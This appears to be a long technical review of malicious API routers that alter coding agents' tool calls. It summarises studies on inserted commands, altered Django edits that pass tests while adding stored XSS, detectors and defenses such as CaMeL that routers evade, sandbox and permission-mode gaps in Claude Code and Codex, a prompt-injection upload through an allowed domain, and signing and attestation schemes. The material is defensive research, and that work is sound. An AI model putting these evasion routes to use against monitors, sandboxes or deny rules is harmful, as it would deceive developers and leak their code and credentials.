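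If tampering is rare, most alerts can be false even with a modest false-alarm rate. Suppose a router alters one in every 1,000 commands and an agent receives 10,000 commands. At the higher setting, the screening would flag about 9 of the 10 altered commands, along with about 670 harmless ones. Only around one alert in 76 would be real. The approval figures from Claude Code suggest that few developers would still be reading closely after so many false alarms. Liu and colleagues recommend using the screening to decide which calls a person should review first.

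For each exchange, the log records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone later edits the record. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 entries take less than 13 megabytes. The log doesn't block anything, but if a router turns out to be malicious, the developer can use it to find which sessions went through that router and which credentials need to be replaced.

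The fingerprint protects only the response that arrived, so if the router had already altered it, the log preserves the altered version. Finding the change would require comparing the log with the provider's own copy. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* advises removing secrets from requests before logging them and keeping the log where the router can't reach it.

Token counts may offer another clue. Luo and colleagues note that some alterations need an extra model call, charged to the user's own key, which roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn. A router that makes simpler changes would not cause this increase.

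Xie and colleagues conclude from the April tests that all three defenses can be evaded. They add that a safeguard that examines only responses cannot protect secrets in the requests.

### Detectors built for other threats

Luo and colleagues tested detectors on altered code instead of conspicuous commands. They used 353 altered solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection and 58 altered fixes for Django, a web framework. They ran each detector on the part of the exchange where it worked best and set it to flag no more than 5 percent of harmless cases. A detector that flagged cases at random would therefore catch about 5 percent of the altered ones.

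A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, did best. It caught 30 percent of the altered APPS solutions but only 9 percent of the Django fixes, or about 5 of 58, where about 3 would be expected by chance. A classifier trained to recognize prompt injection caught 2 percent on APPS and 9 percent on Django. A filter on tool names and a set of policy rules caught nothing in either test.

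The altered code had few of the signs these detectors look for. It was valid and plausible, and the agent received it through an ordinary tool. A prompt-injection classifier searches for instructions aimed at a model, but an altered response doesn't have to contain any. Luo and colleagues say that a monitor tuned to a particular repository can flag some altered edits, though not reliably.

They also tested defenses against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office, messaging and travel tasks. AgentDojo involves no coding, so the results show how the defenses respond to altered output but not how well they would protect a repository. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and completed 87.2 percent of its users' tasks when there was no tampering. With no defense in place, the router's inserted action succeeded in 74.6 percent of cases.

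| Defense | How it works | Inserted actions that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiter | Marks outside text so that the model treats it as data | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| KAD | Checks the text that the model generates | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | Keeps the plan for a task separate from untrusted data | 14.5%, then 50.1% once the router adapted | 37.9% |

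Delimiter and Sandwich try to influence the model before it responds, so they have no direct way to stop a change made afterward.

In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a separate program carries out the plan while restricting what untrusted data can affect. The router's success rate was 14.5 percent at first but rose to 50.1 percent after a single adaptation. CaMeL treats the plan as trustworthy because it comes from the model, but a plan that passes through a router may have been altered.

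The agent also completed far fewer tasks with these defenses in place. With CaMeL, it completed fewer than half as many as it did with no defense and no tampering, and none of the travel tasks. The defenses may not account for the whole drop, because Luo and colleagues measured task completion while the router was tampering, and an inserted action can disrupt a task by itself. Their own signature scheme, which checks a call's origin, blocked every inserted action, yet the agent still completed only 80.9 percent of the tasks.

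### What a narrow allow-list achieves

An allow-list can block a call without evidence that the call is harmful. This is useful for something like the date library, which contains little that a reviewer or detector would flag. A list limited to packages the project already uses would still block the library, because it isn't on the list.

The check also runs on the developer's machine without consulting a model, so a router can't alter the verdict.

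A shorter allow-list protects better, because an inserted call can use anything on the list. Cursor's default network setting allows the date library and a great many other packages, far more than a list of a few dozen named packages would. With the short list, the developer has to approve each new dependency by hand, which takes little effort in a mature project but could be tiresome in a new one. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, as the blocked mirror sites show.

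In Claude Code, a developer can enforce such a list with a hook. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recommends writing the hook to deny any command it can't interpret. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code doesn't block the call. The call goes on to the usual permission checks, and in a session that approves everything, it runs. A mistyped file path in the settings can also disable the hook without warning. Developers can test the hook by asking the agent to install a harmless package that isn't on the list.

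## Altered code edits that still pass the tests

An allow-list can block an unfamiliar package, but it has no effect on changes to the project's own source code. Editing source files is a coding agent's main job, so permission systems usually allow it without requiring approval. A router could alter an edit so that the repair still works but the code is less secure. The tests would then pass, and the agent would report success.

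Luo and colleagues call this outcome False-Green Verification, after the green mark that testing tools show for a pass. In their experiments, a router changed one edit and kept the surrounding text consistent with it. Passing tests were poor evidence that the code was what the model had written. They also claim that no signal available to developers reveals the change, but they did not fully test this. In their main example, the altered line should appear in the diff, and common security scanners have a rule for it.

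### The Django and APPS experiments

The results below come from the July 2026 version of the study, which has a different title and different figures from the May version.

In the first experiment, Luo and colleagues ran five models on each of 12 of 18 Django issues from SWE-bench, for 60 instances. Public tests checked whether the repair worked, and a hidden security test checked whether the code still had a particular protection. The second experiment used programming problems from APPS.

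| Result | Share | Out of | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security test failed | 69.0% | Altered Django runs | 40 of 58 |
| Hidden security test failed | 10.5% | Unaltered Django runs | 6 of 57 |
| Public tests passed | 51.7% | Altered Django runs | 30 of 58 |
| Public tests passed | 58.1% or 61.0% | Unaltered Django runs | 36 of 59, for the higher figure |
| Code carried the weakness | 99.7% | Altered APPS solutions that passed the public tests | 352 of 353 |

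The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. A rate of 69.0 percent isn't possible with 60 runs, but it matches 40 of 58, and Luo and colleagues used 58 altered Django edits in their other tests. Two of the 60 instances probably produced no usable result.

In their introduction, Luo and colleagues write that the security test failed in 69.0 percent of cases "with public tests still passing". That can't be true of all 40 runs that failed the security test, because only about 30 runs passed the public tests. They don't report how many runs had both results. If the counts in the table are right, the false-green rate on Django is between 12 and 30 of the altered runs, or 20.7 to 51.7 percent.

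Many of the altered runs that failed the public tests would probably have failed anyway, since the models often didn't solve the issue without tampering. The pass rate for unaltered runs is 58.1 percent in the paper's table and 61.0 percent in its text. The higher figure matches 36 passes in 59 runs, but no whole number of passes in 57 to 60 runs gives 58.1 percent, so the table may use a different set of runs or a different way of averaging. The alteration lowered the pass rate by only 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on which figure is used.

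The sample is also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for 40 of 58 runs (69.0 percent) is about 56 to 79 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same 12 issues recur with each model and all come from one project. The gap between 69.0 and 10.5 percent is still far too large to be due to chance.

The 99.7 percent for APPS is a share of the solutions that passed the public tests, not of all altered solutions. The router added the weakness on purpose and the tests didn't check for it, so one would expect a figure close to 100 percent. The figure means the tests filtered out almost none of the altered code. It doesn't estimate how often real routers make such changes or how often a reviewer would miss them. For Django, the insecure share of the runs that passed could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

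### One changed line in Claude Code

Luo and colleagues also followed a single alteration through the production version of Claude Code. The task was to fix a real bug in Django's `join` filter, which combines a list into one piece of text for a web page. Django normally escapes such text, converting characters that have a special role in HTML so that the browser displays them instead of acting on them. A Django ticket about the bug includes a test that fails because `join` still escapes its separator when the developer has turned escaping off.

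The model repaired `join` correctly. The router changed one line in a different function, the `escape` filter, so that the filter marked text as safe without escaping it. On a site that relied on this filter, one visitor could submit text that would run as code in another visitor's browser (stored cross-site scripting). Claude Code applied the edit, the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The result was the same with all five models.

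### Why permissions, tests and the agent's report miss it

A permission system that decides by type of action treats the altered edit like any other change to a source file. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code's auto mode normally make such changes without asking, and Anthropic states that Claude Code's cloud sessions approve them in every mode. Manual mode on the developer's own machine would show the developer the edit first, but the altered line would look plausible and appear among many others.

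Auto mode checks some code later, when the agent tries to commit or push it. The classifier looks for changes that would leak secrets when run or expose more of a deployed system. A filter altered so that it no longer escapes text doesn't clearly fall under any of the published rules on code content, and the default exceptions permit writing security-related code as part of the task. The most useful rule here is probably the one that blocks the agent from merging a pull request no human has approved, because it gives a person a chance to catch the altered line before it reaches the shared codebase.

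Tests miss the change because they check only the inputs that someone thought to include. A test that a page displays the name "Anna" passes even if the site doesn't escape HTML, because the name contains nothing to escape. To catch the missing escaping, a test would need an input with characters such as "<".

Django's own test suite includes a test that gives the `escape` filter an ampersand and checks the output. The altered filter should fail that test. Luo and colleagues don't say which tests they ran, but they most likely ran only the ones related to `join`. A developer who ran the full suite might well have caught the change.

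More thorough testing also catches more of the faults that agents introduce without any tampering. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluated agents that repair security vulnerabilities. More than 97 percent of the top three agents' patches passed when tested with a single input known to trigger the vulnerability, and 75 to 82 percent passed when tested with several such inputs. Only about half also kept the program's intended behavior.

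In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for insecure code that passes its tests. They gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, and confirmed 170 such patches in 1,030 runs (16.5 percent). In about half of these patches, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 31 percent it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in the rest its protection was incomplete. One agent was supposed to fix a program that sent outside input to the shell. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

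GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current agents may do better. But Bai and colleagues reviewed only patches that a scanner or a risk score had flagged, so they would have missed any weakness that neither detected.

The agent's report provides little evidence beyond the test results. The agent reports a verified fix because the tests it ran passed. The model never proposed the altered line, so it has no particular reason to mention it. If it noticed the line in a later turn and warned the developer, the warning would have to pass through the same router that altered the code.

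### What a reader of the diff could catch

Luo and colleagues state that there is "no developer-side signal" of the change on APPS, and they describe the Django diffs as correct. They count an alteration as successful if everything the developer inspects afterward looks much the same. Their main results support the claim that test results and the agent's messages meet this standard. But they did not ask people to review the diffs or include a conventional security scanner among their detectors, and they concede that a tuned monitor can flag some of the edits.

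The Django example shows why it helps to read the diff. The ticket concerns the `join` filter, but the altered line is in the `escape` filter. Anyone who compared each changed line with the task would have reason to ask why the agent had touched a second function, even without knowing what the new line did. The developer should get the diff directly from version control, because a summary written by the model also passes through the router.

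An alteration would be harder to spot if the changed line were inside the function that needed repair. The change would then be within the scope of the task, and the reader would have to understand its effect on security. Alterations are harder still to spot in APPS, where the model writes a whole program from scratch and there is no earlier version for comparison.

Developers may miss such edits, especially if they aren't looking for security problems. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) had 150 participants review code that contained vulnerabilities. Participants explicitly asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find one as those who were not. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the change.

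*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. Human reviewers took substantially longer over the security-related ones and accepted fewer of them. A weakness hidden in a routine repair, such as a fix for how a list appears on a page, would probably not get that extra attention. Teams that use a router could ask for a security review of every agent edit, but that would take time and may become as automatic as approving prompts.

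#### Scanners and model reviewers

A security scanner applies the same rules regardless of a reviewer's mood or expectations. The altered line in the Django example calls the function that marks text as safe, and at least two common Python tools check for that call. Astral's *suspicious-mark-safe-usage (S308)* warns that the call bypasses Django's protection against cross-site scripting. Bandit's *B703* reports it with medium severity and high confidence. Luo and colleagues used neither tool for their main results, but a scan of the changed lines would very likely have produced a warning.

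The warning might still have gone unread. The function has legitimate uses, including several in Django itself, so a scan of the whole project would bury the new warning among old ones. Scanning only the changed lines avoids this. A team that blocks only high-severity findings would also let the line through.

Scanners are much weaker against vulnerabilities that don't involve a recognizable call. *Broken by Default* (2026) collected 90 pieces of model-written C and Python code and used a mathematical solver to prove that each was vulnerable. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found none of them. When asked to review their own code for security, the models identified 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable, or 79 percent. Because all 89 were vulnerable, the experiment didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

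Bai and colleagues had less success with model reviewers. Some of their frameworks assign one model to write code and another to review it, and these reviewers did not catch the confirmed failures. Different models and tasks may explain much of the gap, but the instructions also differed. The reviewers in *Broken by Default* were explicitly asked to look for vulnerabilities, while Bai and colleagues added no security instructions beyond those in the task. If the instructions contributed to the gap, that would match what Braz and Aeberhard found with human reviewers.

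A developer can improve the odds of catching altered edits by asking a model to review the final diff for security, using a connection that bypasses the router.

### What a diff can't establish

A diff shows what changed but not who wrote it. If a careful reader finds that the `escape` filter no longer escapes text, the model may have made a mistake or the router may have altered the edit. Both are plausible, because the hidden security test also failed in about one in ten of the unaltered Django runs.

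The developer should remove the line whether the model or the router added it. But a developer who blames a careless model will keep using the router. Finding out which one added the line requires an origin check, such as the signature scheme from the same paper.

Reading the diff before merging also comes too late for some kinds of harm. The Django weakness does nothing until somebody deploys the site, so a review at the end of the session is soon enough. Other code runs much earlier, because agents routinely run the test suite after an edit. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to evaluate the code as well as the command when the agent runs code it has written to a file. This gives the classifier a second chance to catch a harmful edit that skipped review, provided the command reaches it and the router hasn't interfered with the request.

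## Sandboxes and deny rules that ignore where a command came from

A router can interfere with a classifier's review if the review passes through it, but it can't change a limit that the developer's own machine enforces. A sandbox blocks a forbidden write or connection whether the model or the router wrote the command. Claude Code also applies its deny rules locally, without calling a model.

Both controls have exceptions, and a router can use any exception the model can use. Even a sandbox with no exceptions lets the agent change the project's code, and everything the agent reads still goes to the router.

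### What the sandbox limits

Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes from existing operating-system tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system checks a command's access to files and the network while the command runs, so the limits don't depend on how the command is worded. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the same limits apply to any programs the command starts.

Anthropic describes a small proxy that Claude Code runs on the developer's machine to control network access. Sandboxed commands can't connect to the internet directly, and the proxy checks each host they try to reach against a list of allowed domains. The proxy is separate from the router that carries the model's responses, so the router can't change which connections the proxy allows.

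The defaults differ between the two products:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | The same, plus Codex's own file operations |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer adds | The workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network access | No domains allowed at first | Off |
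| Read-only paths inside the project | Agent settings, shell startup files, Git hooks and similar files | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
| If the sandbox can't enforce its limits | Commands run without it when it fails to start | Codex refuses to run the command |

Codex has the most extensive safety system of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, combining policy rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox on three operating systems. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows.

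Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so it does not restrict an altered edit made with the editing tool. Hooks and the web-fetching tool also run outside the sandbox. To put everything inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox runtime.

Turning on the sandbox can also remove a check, because its auto-allow setting lets Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking, even in Manual mode. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. That should leave developers with more attention for the remaining prompts, but an inserted command that stays within the sandbox's limits will run without anyone seeing it first. Developers can instead choose the regular permissions setting, which keeps both the prompts and the limits.

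### When a command needs more access

Codex normally asks the developer or a reviewing agent before a command goes beyond the sandbox. A developer can turn off these prompts by setting the approval policy to `never`, which OpenAI notes works with any sandbox setting. If the sandbox is on, an inserted command that needs the network then fails because nobody can grant an exception.

In Claude Code, the request to run outside the sandbox is part of the tool call. The model normally makes this request after a command has failed in the sandbox. However, a router that can change the tool call can add the request as well. The outcome depends on the permission mode, and so does the outcome for a command that would delete a critical directory, such as the developer's home directory:

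| Permission mode | Request to run outside the sandbox | Deletion of a critical directory |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and `acceptEdits` | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| `auto` | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it | Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs without a prompt | Developer decides, unless they have turned this prompt off |

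The sandbox is therefore a weak safeguard in `bypassPermissions` mode unless the developer changes its settings. This mode lets commands leave the sandbox and lets sandboxed commands connect to hosts outside the allowed list. Auto mode has a related weakness, because each command can include a list of extra hosts for the classifier to approve, and that list also arrives in the model's response.

Anthropic documents three settings that close these gaps:

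- Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore requests to leave the sandbox.
- Setting `strictAllowlist` to `true` blocks every host that is not on the list, in any permission mode, and rejects the extra hosts that a command carries.
- Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run.

With these settings, neither a tired developer nor a misled classifier can approve an exception during the session. An organization can enforce equivalent limits for all its developers through centrally managed settings.

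Exceptions that the developer approved earlier still apply. Claude Code lets developers list commands to run outside the sandbox, because some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it. These commands still go through the usual permission checks, but in `bypassPermissions` mode they normally run without a prompt. Codex has rules that let commands starting with given words run outside its sandbox, and developers sometimes make these rules very broad. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found "a sizable minority" of users who allowed every command that starts with `python`. Python can run almost any program, so an inserted command could do a great deal under such a rule.

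Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, originally avoided this problem by running the entire agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the virtual machine's limits. Anthropic later moved the agent outside because any failure in the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, but the code the agent runs is still inside.

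### Deny rules and the actions no mode approves

Claude Code's deny rules apply even in `bypassPermissions` mode, and no allow rule can make an exception to them. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's AWS command-line tool also blocks a harmless listing command that the developer has separately allowed. Anthropic adds that a deny rule applies if any part of a combined command matches it, so a router couldn't get a forbidden command past the rule just by attaching it to an ordinary test run.

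A deny rule can also cover a whole tool. Claude Code then cannot use the tool, so a call inserted by a router should fail. Claude Code also omits the tool from what it sends the model, but that alone would not stop a router from inserting a call.

Deny rules for shell commands match only the command's text, and deny rules for files have a similar gap. A rule against reading a password file covers Claude Code's file tools and common commands such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file itself. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds these file rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so the operating system blocks the script too.

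Deny rules also have an exception for mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. On a machine without managed settings, a mod the developer has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would block, unless the developer is logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Connecting with an API key doesn't count as such a login, and many router users connect that way, so they should check what their mods can approve.

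Apart from deny rules, Anthropic lists actions that no permission mode approves automatically. They include:

- calls that match one of the developer's ask rules;
- calls to connected services for which the organization requires approval;
- tools that need an answer from the user;
- commands that would delete a critical directory, or that Claude Code can't rule out as dangerous deletions;
- certain messages between separate Claude Code sessions;
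- access to files outside the working directories, if the developer has turned on the settings that block it.

"No automatic approval" can mean that the classifier decides instead of a person. As the table above shows, auto mode sends the deletion of a critical directory to the classifier, and a router might be able to interfere with that review. An ask rule that names the command is safer here because Claude Code then prompts the developer even in auto mode. Anthropic says the check on deletions guards against the model's mistakes, but the check depends only on the command, so it applies equally to an inserted one.

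Claude Code also protects files that could change its own behavior, such as its settings and hooks. But in `bypassPermissions` mode, it lets its editing tool change them without asking, and the sandbox doesn't cover that tool. A deny rule for those files blocks these edits.

### The date library in a sandbox

With network access off, Codex's sandbox stops the inserted command from installing the date library unless the developer or a reviewing agent approves the connection. If the approval policy is `never`, the install fails.

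In Claude Code's Manual mode, with sandboxed commands allowed automatically, the developer first gets a prompt when the install tries to reach the registry. The prompt is about the registry's host, which is the same for the date library as for every other package. If, during an earlier legitimate install, the developer chose not to be asked again, Claude Code has saved that choice for future sessions, and the inserted install runs without a prompt.

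Once the registry is on the allowed list, the sandbox won't block the date library in either product. OpenAI warns that domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Some packages run a script as they install, but the sandbox still limits where that script can write and lets it connect only to the listed hosts. Those limits would matter a great deal if the package were malicious, but the date library is harmless.

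OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs the packages that the project specifies during a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. The inserted install would fail offline, while the project's own packages would already be in place. But an altered edit could add the date library to the project's list of dependencies, and a later setup phase could then install it.

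When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows it to reach expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This policy would catch a connection to an unknown server, but probably not a package installed from a registry that employees use every day.

#### Data leaving through an allowed domain

Allowing a domain can permit more than the developer intended. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because its destination was approved.

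This was a prompt injection, but the filter checked only the destination, so an inserted command could have had the same result. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It concludes that allowing a domain grants access to every function the domain offers. Allowing a code-hosting site, for example, permits uploads as well as downloads.

By default, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox relies on the host name that a command gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore cautions that sandboxed code may be able to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. Organizations that need a stricter limit can run their own proxy that inspects the traffic.

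### Harm inside the project and after the session

The sandbox has to let the agent change the project, or the agent would be of little use. It therefore also lets the agent save an altered source file, such as the Django filter that stopped escaping text but still passed its tests, or run a command that deletes the developer's unfinished work.

Codex limits the damage from deletion by keeping the `.git` directory, which holds the project's history, read-only. A sandboxed command can delete uncommitted changes but not earlier commits. As a result, an ordinary commit should also need permission to leave the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox protects Git's hooks and configuration but generally not the history itself, so a copy on another machine is more important for its users. OpenAI advises developers to commit often and to start each task with no uncommitted changes.

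Other harm occurs later, when someone runs the code outside the sandbox. OpenAI notes that other tools or users may run scripts, build steps and package manager hooks without the original limits. If a router alters a build script, the sandbox contains the script while the agent runs the tests, but the script has all of the developer's access once the developer runs the same build in an ordinary terminal. A deployment server may give it even more access, such as the passwords for the live site. Running builds in a container with few credentials reduces this risk, but code that reaches the live site still has whatever access the site has.

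### What the router still receives

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment can stop such an attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

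Blocking a command's network access is not enough to keep secrets from a router. When a command prints the contents of a file, the agent adds them to the conversation and sends the conversation through the router, so any secret in the file leaves the machine. Protecting secrets therefore requires limiting what the agent can read.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Developers must list the files and environment variables they want to protect, because Anthropic provides no built-in list. They also need a matching deny rule for Claude Code's own reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox. A broader setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops the file tools from reading outside the project and usually keeps sandboxed commands from reading the home directory. In Codex, a developer can write a permission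 profile that allows reads only of the workspace and the system files that common tools need.

Claude Code can also hide a credential while letting commands use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the local proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts the developer has approved. If the command prints the credential, the router receives only the placeholder. Masking works for environment variables on every platform the sandbox supports. On macOS, however, Claude Code blocks masked files entirely, so tools that need them stop working.

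None of these settings can hide the source code the agent needs for its task. If the developer doesn't trust the router with that code, the agent shouldn't use that router for the project.

### Why the 0 percent scores don't settle how well sandboxes work

The July experiment scored agents only on the calls they refused to run, and Codex ran with the sandbox off in the main comparison, so the 0 percent results provide little evidence about containment.

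OpenAI says auto-review keeps the sandbox on, but a download that the sandbox blocked could still have counted as a call that Codex hadn't denied.

A direct test would run the same 400 calls with the sandbox on and record what each one accomplished. A sandbox with no network access and no exceptions should stop the download in the SQLFluff example. It would probably stop few of the 100 calls that introduce bugs, because most of them only need to write to project files. The result for the 100 calls that leak data would depend on what the researchers counted as a leak, because the sandbox might block every connection to an outside server while the router collected the same data from the conversation.

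## Signed tool calls and attested routers

A sandbox limits what an inserted command can do, but the developer still can't tell whether the model proposed it. Two 2026 proposals add a way to check. In sign-c, from Luo and colleagues, the provider's side signs each tool call, and a small program on the developer's machine verifies the signature before the agent acts. In AEGIS, from Xie and colleagues, the router runs inside protected hardware, and the developer's machine checks which code the router is running before sending a request.

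Both designs stopped the tampering tried in their tests, and each added only a few milliseconds to a typical request. Neither is in general use. Large providers sign some parts of their responses, but a coding agent can't use those signatures to check where a tool call came from.

### What sign-c signs

sign-c adds two programs. A gateway on the provider's side sits in front of the model and holds a private signing key. A "shim" sits next to the agent and holds the matching public key. The agent sends its traffic through the shim, so neither the agent nor the model's API has to change.

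When the model responds, the gateway makes a short record of the request and of what the response would cause the agent to do. In the notation used earlier, $q$ is the request and $r^{\text{act}}$ is the action part of the response. The record, which Luo and colleagues call a binding, is

$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(r^{\text{act}})) \rangle$$

Here $s$ identifies the session and $t$ the turn. The function $\kappa$ puts its input into a standard form, and $H$ is a hash. For a response, the standard form contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, plus the reason the model stopped. It leaves out the model's explanation and the token counts.

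The gateway signs $b$. The shim then computes its own version of $b$ from the request it sent and the tool calls it received. It passes the response to the agent only if the two versions match and the signature is valid.

In the running example, the model asks to run the test suite. The first line below shows the call as the model might produce it, and the second shows the same call as an honest router might deliver it:

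```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "npm test", "timeout": 60}}
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"timeout": 60, "command": "npm test"}, "id": "call_1"}
```

Suppose the standard form always lists fields alphabetically. Both lines then become the same text and have the same hash, so the shim accepts the call. If the router changes the timeout from 60 to 61, the standard form changes by one character, the hashes differ, and the shim rejects the call. It would reject an install of the date library for the same reason. The router can calculate a hash for its own version, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

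| What the shim receives | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's call with its fields in a different order | Accepted |
| The model's call with a different explanation beside it | Accepted, because the signature doesn't cover the explanation |
| The model's call with a changed argument | Rejected |
| The model's call plus an install of the date library | Rejected, because the list of calls differs |
| A genuine signed call from an earlier turn | Rejected, because the turn number differs |

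The second row means that a router could still mislead a developer at a permission prompt, but only about a call the model made. If the agent takes a command's description from the call's arguments, the signature covers that description too. Some agents instead run code that the model writes in the body of its response. The standard form would need an extension to cover that code.

The request hash helps against a router that adds an instruction to the request. The shim also signs each outgoing request, so the gateway can reject an altered one before the model receives it. However, Luo and colleagues define the standard form by tool calls and the stop reason, and they don't specify how much of a request's text it includes. A router could still change any text that the standard form leaves out. An optional encryption layer would prevent this by encrypting the message body between the shim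 and the gateway, leaving only fields such as the model's name readable.

### Why signing the whole response fails

Signing the entire response would be simpler, but honest routers often rearrange fields, change spacing or reassemble a response that arrived in pieces. A signature over the exact bytes would then fail even without tampering.

Luo and colleagues tested signatures that differed in what they covered, using 439 pairs of original and altered APPS solutions. A signature over the raw bytes failed if a router reordered even one field. A signature that included the explanation rejected every reformatted response, while one that left out the tool calls caught no tampering. Of the versions tested, only a signature over the standard form caught all the tampering without rejecting legitimate traffic.

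Encrypting everything end to end would also protect the tool calls, but the router could no longer read which model the developer had requested. It therefore could not choose where to send the request, and making that choice is a router's main purpose.

The design resembles DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), an email standard. A message may pass through mail servers that its sender doesn't control, so the sender's domain signs the body and selected headers, and the receiving server verifies them with a public key that the domain publishes. The servers in between can read and forward the message but can't change the signed parts unnoticed. DKIM tolerates some reformatting, but its rules are for email and don't cover reordered fields in a tool call. DKIM alone doesn't make a missing signature suspicious, since legitimate mail can arrive unsigned.

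An earlier proposal, *AEX* (2026), handles honest changes by having the party that transforms a request or response sign a receipt, so the client can trace the delivered output back to its source. This might suit a router that converts between providers' formats, a case sign-c has not been shown to handle. But the client has to trust whoever signs the receipts, which may include the router.

### How keys fixed in advance expose a missing signature

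A router that can't forge a signature could remove it instead, so the developer needs to know whether the provider should have signed the response. *llm_sign*, an open-source library for verifying signed responses, has a mode that accepts both signed and unsigned providers and reports whether a signature is present. If software using this mode accepts any response that doesn't cause an error, it would also accept one whose signature the router had removed.

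sign-c avoids this by storing the provider's public key in the shim beforehand, along with a rule that responses on this route must carry a signature. The shim treats a missing signature as a failure. The router can then deliver the genuine tool calls or cause a visible error, but it can't quietly substitute its own.

The key has to reach the developer by a path the router doesn't control. If the developer can contact the provider directly, the shim can download the key from the provider's website. If all traffic has to pass through the router, the key can come inside a signed copy of the shim. Browsers similarly ship with a list of sites they will contact only over an encrypted connection. This protection fails if the router's operator also supplies the shim, because the operator could include its own key. Developers who buy from a reseller would therefore have to get the shim somewhere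 else.

### What the sign-c tests covered

Luo and colleagues replayed the altered APPS and Django code that they had used to test detectors, and sign-c rejected all of it. It also blocked every inserted action on AgentDojo. In the Claude Code example, the shim discarded the edit that would have stopped Django's `escape` filter from escaping text. Any change to a signed field should make verification fail, so a perfect score is less surprising than it would be for a detector. The tests mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly.

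The figures for unaltered traffic are more informative. The shim rejected none of 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses and none of the original versions of the altered code. If those 694 responses represent ordinary traffic, the true rate of wrongly rejected responses could still be as high as about 0.4 percent.

This traffic may not represent honest routing well, because it all went through New API and the honest changes consisted of reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test responses reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats, although coding agents commonly receive streamed responses and many routers convert formats. The standard form includes each call's identifier, so a router that assigned new identifiers during a conversion would cause a false rejection. sign-c would also reject tool calls that the free routers described earlier build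 from a model's plain text, because the provider would have signed a response containing no calls.

The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, about two-thirds of it in the gateway's signing step. The median model response took 17.8 seconds, so the overhead was 0.0167 percent. For a one-second response, the same work would add about 0.3 percent, which a developer still wouldn't notice. Signing and verifying the request adds another 0.16 milliseconds.

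The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, without any provider taking part, on the same router software that carried the altered traffic. A provider's own signer would do the same cryptographic work, but it would also need to manage keys and run reliably across a large service. Luo and colleagues write that a single provider or user could adopt sign-c alone. A provider could sign without waiting for its competitors, but a user whose provider doesn't sign has nothing to verify.

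### How AEGIS verifies a router

AEGIS doesn't need the provider's help. It moves the router's decryption of requests and responses into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even someone with full control of the operating system should be unable to read or modify what the enclave is processing.

The part of the router inside the enclave does little more than receive the encrypted request, replace the developer's router credential with the provider's key, and forward the body unchanged. It returns the response in the same way. It can send requests only to a fixed list of addresses in its code. A host outside the enclave handles login, billing and the choice of provider account, and has access only to encrypted text and details such as token counts.

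Attestation gives the developer evidence that the enclave is running this code and not a version that rewrites tool calls. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into it. The hardware can then issue a signed statement containing the measurement.

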